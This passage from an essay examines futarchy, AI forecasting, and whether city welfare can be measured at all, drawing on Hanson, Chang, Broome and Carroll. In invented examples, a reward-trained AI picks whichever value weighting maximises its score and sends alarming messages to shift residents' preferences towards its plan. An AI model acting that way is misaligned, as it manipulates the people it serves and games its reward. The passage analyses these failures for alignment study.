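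The most valuable thing futarchy offers for hard-to-measure goals is that traders convert a late and expensive survey into a number people can use now. The council needs each measurement only once, when the bets fall due, so it can afford a far more thorough survey than anyone could use to train an AI system every month. But the people who design and carry out policies, unlike the traders, can still put hidden effort into raising the score instead of achieving the goal. If a ranking of city centres counted towards the score, for example, officials would have a reason to repaint whatever the judges visit.

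Hanson proposes several protections for the welfare measure. Independent agencies would collect the same data, and the official figure would be the median of their results. Markets could not approve a policy that substantially changed how anyone measured welfare. A second market could veto a proposal if its prices implied that the proposal would lower welfare as the representatives would define it a year later. This rewards people for spotting flaws in the current definition that politicians are likely to fix. The median protects against one corrupt agency, but not against a policy that misleads all the agencies in the same way. A policy might do this by discouraging victims from talking to anyone.

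People could also change the outcome itself. Hanson's closest example is Roger Duronio, an employee of the investment firm PaineWebber. In 2002 he bet $20,000 that its share price would fall, then set off a destructive program on about 1,000 of its computers. The program did $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall, and investigators soon caught him. To sway a decision this way, Hanson says, someone would have to commit to harming the nation if the decision went one way but not the other, and have a great deal of money or convince people who do. He considers this unlikely.

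Traders are unlikely to be able to change a whole country's GDP to win a bet. But Hanson recognises that most decisions are too small to have a visible effect on national welfare, and suggests using narrower measures for them, such as regional welfare or the profits of a stadium. Fewer people are needed to move a narrower measure, so it is easier for someone to change the outcome they have bet on. A security firm, for example, might be able to change the number of burglaries recorded in one district.

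### Trials of futarchy

The main users of these markets so far are organisations that manage money through software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Butter's *futarchy today* (2024), a slide deck from a company that builds such markets, describes two kinds. MetaDAO uses the price of a digital token. People trade the token in two markets, one whose trades stand only if a proposal passes and one whose trades stand only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the first market by a set margin. Butter's own method uses a chosen statistic to decide which projects receive funding.

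MetaDAO's approach avoids the long wait because the trades can settle as soon as the organisation decides. It replaces the welfare measure with the token's price, which is only an estimate of the future. That may be good enough for an organisation whose members mainly want their tokens to be worth more, but a city has no token whose price reflects how its thirteen-year-olds turn out.

Experience with these markets has also shown how people can exploit the rule. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for proposers to raise the price in the "pass" market above the price in the "fail" market without creating matching value. To take an invented example, a proposer could promise to buy a large number of tokens, but only if the proposal passes. The post concludes that a robust version can't yet run without human reviewers. Futarchy would then depend again on somebody's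 judgement of which proposals are honest.

Butter planned trials with two blockchain organisations, Uniswap and Optimism, for early 2025. Optimism ran its trial that spring with play money. Forecasters chose five projects for grants by predicting how much each would increase the money that users deposited over about three months. The deposits fell far short of the predictions. Regressional Goodhart could explain part of the shortfall, since picking the projects with the highest estimates tends to favour overestimates. The trial was too small to show whether the forecasters chose better projects than a committee would have, and too short to test forecasts over ten years.

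### How well anyone forecasts the distant future

Most evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections, sales and other questions that settle within months. *Hewitt on Futarchy*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to a critic, acknowledges that direct comparisons with other methods have covered relatively short periods, but argues that success over those periods is a reason to try longer ones.

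In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored predictions that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where expertise gave no advantage in the short run. Expertise can therefore improve some forecasts decades ahead, but the researchers deliberately picked things that change slowly. They also asked what would happen, whereas a council needs to know what difference its policy would make.

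AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The usual test is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 on its benchmark, ForecastBench, while the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute expected language models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants.

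These results mostly cover questions that settled within weeks or months. A one-year-old system can't have a track record on ten-year forecasts. Researchers could test an AI system on old questions, but its training data may include the answers, and this problem gets worse with older questions.

### What stronger forecasters would change

Cheap, capable AI forecasters would help small markets most. A council can't expect many people to study its youth programme for a possible gain of 0.5% a year, but AI traders could study it for very little money. Other traders could also check prices against the AI traders' independent estimates, as they seemed to do with Metaculus forecasts on Manifold. Bots already did a large share of the trading on Manifold when Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the prices, so automation alone is not enough. The bots would have to make their own estimates, which current AI systems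 are much better at than earlier ones.

Better forecasters would also reduce the bias in conditional prices, as long as they learned what officials know before the price was set. In the boom and slump example, traders who could see the boom coming would price adoption at 75. The council would also have to let the market decide. Traders would then price rejection at 80, and the market would reject the policy. If ministers instead kept the decision and adopted the policy in every boom, even perfect forecasters could not give a meaningful price for a boom without it.

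Markets work partly because traders make different mistakes, and a market full of copies of one AI model could lose that advantage. If the model wrongly believed that mentoring has no lasting effect, every copy would make the same bet, and the price would look like a consensus. AI checkers have a similar problem when they share the blind spots of the systems they check. Operators could ask for traders built on different models, but many models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. A trader with better information would eventually profit from the mistake, but might have to wait ten years for a ten-year question to resolve.

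Better forecasting does not improve the index, because traders get paid for predicting the number that the statisticians publish. A perfect forecaster would predict that number under every proposal, including those that deceive the statisticians, and a council that followed the prices would choose whichever deception worked best. The council could also require that a proposal improve the results of an unannounced audit, but somebody would still have to decide what the auditors look for and how much weight to give each part of city life.

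## Whether some goods lack a definite fact to be measured

On the improvement view, capable AI might also find out the right weight for each part of city life. It could do so only if a right weight exists.

### What a fully informed observer could not answer

A question about the city may be hard to answer because the facts are difficult to observe or because its concepts are indeterminate. If an observer knew everything that has happened in the city, what would have happened under every other plan, and what each resident thinks and feels, only conceptual indeterminacy could leave the question unanswered.

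| Question about the city | Could the observer answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many burglaries took place last year? | Yes |
| How many did the youth programme prevent? | Yes, by comparing last year with what would have happened without the programme |
| Was a shoplifter who pushed past a guard a robber? | Only after somebody has ruled on how much force counts |
| Is the city a better place to live than it was? | Yes, if everything that matters improved, but perhaps not if residents are safer and trust each other less |

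Some philosophers will object to the last answer because they think one city can be better than another whatever anyone believes, so an observer who knew everything would know that too. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls people who take this view of hard comparisons *epistemicists*. The test therefore shows which questions the ordinary facts leave open, but it takes a further argument to show that nothing else answers them.

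Suppose the council must choose between two futures. In the *camera city*, cameras cover the streets and burglary is rare, but many residents feel watched. In the *youth city*, the money has gone to the youth programme. Burglary is more common, but residents trust the police and know their neighbours.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that neither city need be better, even though they are not equal, has the following steps:

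1. Neither city is a better place to live than the other.
2. A camera city with one burglary fewer each year is better than the original camera city.
3. This improved camera city is still not better than the youth city.
4. If the two original cities were exactly equal, any improvement to one would put it ahead of the other. By step 3 the improvement does not, so they were not equal.

So the camera city is neither better nor worse than the youth city, nor equal to it. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of the argument that concern preferences go back to the 1950s.

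Steps 1 and 3 are open to doubt. Perhaps the camera city is slightly better and nobody can tell, because people can't compare whole cities precisely enough to detect a difference of one burglary. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee. That person knows everything relevant, since the question is only how the drinks taste to them. An opponent can accept Chang's conclusion about drinks and still deny that it applies to cities.

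Her more general answer doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. She uses salaries and dollars, but the same reasoning works for burglaries. In a series of camera cities that differ only in their number of burglaries, from none to 10,000 a year, the city with none is better than the youth city and the city with 10,000 is worse. If a difference of two burglaries can never turn a worse city into a better one, then some camera city in the series is neither better nor worse than the youth city, since otherwise a single burglary would make the switch. That camera city can't be exactly equal to the youth city either, because then one burglary fewer would make it better and one more would make it worse, a difference of only two burglaries.

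Many people will agree that two burglaries can't make that difference. But people also agree that losing one hair never makes a man bald, and applying that rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang accepts that her argument might depend on vagueness in the same way, and she answers this worry separately.

### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concluded that the options in such cases are *incommensurable*, by which he meant that no comparison holds between them. An observer who knew everything could say only that neither city is better and that they are not equal.

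Chang thinks one thing can be better than another, worse than it, equal to it, or *on a par* with it. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps, each in a single respect, he could eventually be as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny step could turn a comparable pair of artists into an incomparable one. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

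She limits this argument to cases where a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. Suppose that nobody can weigh one resident's well-being against another's, so that a city is better only if someone gains and nobody loses. A city where two residents score 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one where they score 9 and 10. But raising the 9 in the second city to 10 makes that city better than the first, so one small step can make incomparable cities comparable. Most policies have winners and losers, so whether the two cities are on a par or incomparable depends on whether anyone can weigh the winners' gains against the losers' losses.

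Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain of sculptors only seems convincing because the word "comparable" is vague. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness explains all such cases. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely aren't, and for some in between there is no definite answer. Broome treats a vague word as a set of precise versions, or *sharpenings*, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. If "better" is vague in this way, the camera city is better on some sharpenings and not on others, and even a fully informed observer could report only that.

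Broome once supported this view with what he called the *collapsing principle*. Suppose the youth city is definitely not better than the camera city, but it is unsettled whether the camera city is better than the youth city. The camera city then has an advantage, so by the principle it is definitely better. This rules out a range of camera cities that are definitely neither better nor worse than the youth city and shade gradually into better ones, because any city at the upper edge, where it is unsettled whether the city is better, would be definitely better. But Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who wants to spend his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. By the principle, France is a definitely better destination than Ireland, but if "large" is defined strictly enough to exclude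 France, the two are equally good. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but no longer claims that it settles the question.

Broome's other argument concerns repeated choices. Suppose the council turns down a good camera scheme in favour of the youth programme. A year later only a worse camera scheme is available, and the council drops the youth programme for it. The council now has the worse scheme when it could have had the better one. If the youth programme is definitely neither better nor worse than either scheme, both decisions seem permissible, and it is hard to say what the council did wrong. On Broome's account, every sharpening makes at least one decision a mistake, so the council definitely made a mistake, even if there is no answer about which decision it was. An AI adviser could warn of this before the second decision, because it would need to know only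 that one camera scheme is worse than the other. Broome doesn't think it follows that the second decision would be wrong.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and builds a model that contains both. He defines what is better by what it is fitting to prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are on a par in his account if it is reasonable to prefer either one. If the two cities are on a par in this sense and a survey finds residents evenly split between them, neither group is mistaken.

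Chang replies to the vagueness account with a sorting test. Suppose Jack knows everything about the hair of Herbert, a borderline case of baldness. If Jack has to put him in the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile, he can flip a coin. If Jill's coin lands the other way, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack puts Mozart in the pile for artists more creative than Michelangelo and Jill refuses to, they do disagree, and they can argue about it. Even if they weigh the elements of creativity differently, there is still a question about which weighting to adopt.

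The Home Office could settle by rule what counts as robbery, but a minister who flipped a coin to choose between the camera city and the youth city would not have settled the question for the residents. Someone who agrees with Broome can reply that people argue about "better" and not about "bald" because more depends on the answer. Chang tries to rule out this explanation by supposing that nothing depends on how Jack sorts. Even if her fourth relation doesn't exist, her test separates words that an official can define by decree from words that people would keep arguing about.

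The choice between these accounts matters less for AI than for philosophy, because a reward signal is a single number and so always ranks one city above the other or scores them exactly equal.

| Account | What a fully informed observer would report | What a single score gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (epistemicists) | One city is better, or they are equal | Nothing, if the score is accurate enough |
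| Incommensurability (Raz) | No comparison holds | It ranks cities that have no ranking |
| Parity (Chang) | The cities are on a par | It can't distinguish parity from equality or a small lead |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | It adopts one sharpening as if it were the only one |

If a reward model gives the camera city 7.1 and the youth city 7.0, training will push the advisory system towards the camera city as firmly as if the difference were real.

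### Concepts that people contest

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described arguments that may never end but are still worth having. He called a concept *essentially contested* if people agree that it stands for something valuable and complex but disagree about which parts matter most, and each side defends its own use with serious arguments. His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

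"A city worth living in" fits Gallie's description. Anyone who writes a definition of it into a reward signal takes a side in the argument, even if the definition is only a list of weights. But long disagreement doesn't prove there is no answer, since people have disagreed for centuries about questions that turned out to have one. Gallie's account explains why the argument continues, but it doesn't show that the argument must continue.

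Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, finds value judgements in ordinary research on well-being. She calls a claim *mixed* if it states a cause or a correlation but one of its terms depends on a judgement about what is good, such as "The youth programme improves children's well-being." A trial can show that the programme raises school attendance and reduces arrests, but to call that an improvement in well-being, researchers have to assume that those things matter more to a child than, say, afternoons without adults. Similarly, a surrogate index can estimate convictions at age 25 from attendance at 13, but somebody must first choose convictions as the outcome.

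Alexandrova doesn't conclude that such research is mere opinion. She asks researchers to make their value judgements explicit, find out whether people dispute them, and consult those affected. AI could help with all of this, for example by summarising what thousands of residents said about a draft definition. Such summaries would make disagreements easier to see, but might not resolve them.

### Verdicts that hold on every reading

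A defender of the improvement view can reply that many comparisons have definite answers even when the concept is indefinite. If one plan is better than another on every reasonable definition of "a good city", the council can rank the two plans without choosing a definition. A capable system could check thousands of definitions, far more than a person could check by hand.

Suppose that plans score from 0 to 10 on burglary prevention and on trust, and that reasonable people give trust between 30% and 60% of the weight. These are invented scores:

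| Plan | Burglary prevention | Trust | Total if trust counts for 30% | Total if trust counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Cameras on main streets | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Youth programme | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Cameras everywhere | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The youth programme and the main-street cameras each beat doing nothing on every weighting in the range, so the council can be sure that either would be an improvement, but which of the two is better depends on the weighting.

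Some judgments against extreme outcomes are also definite. Neth's condition under which maximising a proxy leaves people worse off than today requires only an ordering of outcomes, which can leave some pairs unranked. A city's residents may have no answer about the best mix of safety and trust and still be right that any city without trust would be worse than their own. So a proxy can fail even when the goal has no exact true value.

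The method becomes risky if the system can choose the weighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule it calls *maximization*, which allows any choice that is not worse than any alternative. "Cameras everywhere" passes, because no other plan beats it on every weighting. A system rewarded for the highest total on any reasonable weighting would choose it and cite the 7.0, although the plan is worse than doing nothing when trust is weighted at 60%. A better survey could later expose a system that had exploited a flaw in an earlier one, but no later evidence will show that 30% was the wrong weight.

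The council could instead judge each plan by its lowest total within the range. The youth programme then wins with 5.6, and "cameras everywhere" comes last with 4.0. But this rule favours cautious plans, and choosing it is also a value judgement. It gives people a reason to dispute the range too, because no measurement fixes which weights are reasonable. If a camera contractor persuaded the council that reasonable people give trust a weight between 20% and 35%, "cameras everywhere" would win, with a lowest total of 6.5.

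Better planning would also make the unsettled cases more common. A badly run city could adopt many plans that are better than its current one on every weighting. Once a capable system has found those plans and the council has adopted them, most of the remaining plans will be better on some weightings and worse on others.

### Answers from long reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano proposed replacing the indefinite question with a definite one. He described giving an AI system a goal by specifying a procedure for working the goal out. The procedure starts from a precise mathematical description of how a particular person thinks and places that person in an imaginary setting with enormous amounts of time and computing power. The goal is whatever the person finally decides it should be. The system only has to estimate the result, without anyone running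 the procedure, much as mathematicians can prove things about numbers too large to write down.

The question "Is the camera city better?" then becomes "What would this person conclude?", which has an answer even if nobody ever learns it. This would replace conceptual indeterminacy with a fact that is very hard to observe, and under the improvement view, AI is expected to reduce that kind of difficulty. A system could probably estimate some of the answer today, since it is hard to imagine that anyone who reflected for a thousand years would recommend making crimes harder to report.

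But reflection may end in different places. Two residents who started with different weightings might each find ever better reasons for their own. Even one person might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. Chang's Jack already has all the relevant facts and powers of reasoning, and his choice of weighting is still open. In her later work, she argues that a person facing options that are on a par can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. If so, a person who reflected long enough might commit to the youth city, and could have committed to the camera city without making a mistake.

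The procedure would still produce a definite answer, but a coin toss would too, so residents would need some other reason to accept the result. It may not be enough that one person's reflection would have ended there. Under futarchy, elected representatives also choose the welfare measure by a procedure, but voters can remove the representatives.

A more modest version would estimate what many different people would conclude after reflection and act only on the conclusions they shared. Agreement among people who started far apart would be some evidence that there was a fact to find, and lasting disagreement would suggest the opposite. But nobody could observe either result, because the reflection never takes place. The council would have no slow, expensive measurement to check the system's estimates against, so it would have to rely on methods for getting honest reports of what a model knows.

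### When measuring changes what people want

Measuring people's values can also change them. Neth borrows the term *value capture* from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses it for cases in which a simple metric displaces the richer values it stood for. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps instead. Neth's example of proxy optimisation is an academic department that counts publications as a measure of successful research and ends up sending journals many versions of the same paper. This becomes value capture if the department's members come to believe that success means publishing more papers.

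Suppose the city publishes a monthly safety score. At first, residents care about many things that it leaves out, such as knowing their neighbours. After ten years of headlines about the score, they judge the city by it. This differs from Goodhart's law, under which the measure drifts away from the goal, because here residents' goals have moved towards the measure. If the police force then surveyed residents about what they wanted, their answers would match the score better than before. An analyst who used the survey as an ordinary check of accuracy would conclude that the score had improved, although the measure was the same and residents had come to care about fewer things.

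A fully informed observer would know what residents wanted before the score was introduced and what they want now, but could not tell from that alone which set of wants the city should serve. In that case, measurement has made the answer indeterminate.

AI systems could cause such changes themselves. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that standard reward-based training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. They show that when a system's actions can change those preferences, training can reward the system for influencing people in ways they would not want.

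For example, using the invented scores above, suppose residents now give trust 60% of the weight, and a year of alarming messages about burglars would lower that to 30%.

| What the system does | Total by residents' original weighting | Total by their weighting after the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the youth programme and sends no messages | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Sends the messages, then puts cameras on main streets | 5.0 | 6.5 |

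If the system's reward is how residents rate the city at the end, the youth programme earns 6.2, because residents' weighting doesn't change without the messages. The messages and cameras earn 6.5, so the system chooses them. Residents will sincerely say they are satisfied, and they will be right by their new weighting, but the city will be worse than it could have been when judged by their original weighting.

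Judging everything by people's original preferences would remove this incentive, but it would also make the system disregard changes in preference that people are glad of. Residents who doubted the youth programme might come to value it after seeing what it did for their children. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

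Part of the problem is only that changes in residents' values are hard to observe. The police force could withhold the safety score and the system's messages from some districts and track what residents care about in both groups of districts, as Facebook kept a comparison group for its quality checks. After a few years, the difference would show how much the score and messages had changed what residents wanted. The council would still have to decide which districts' values to plan for.
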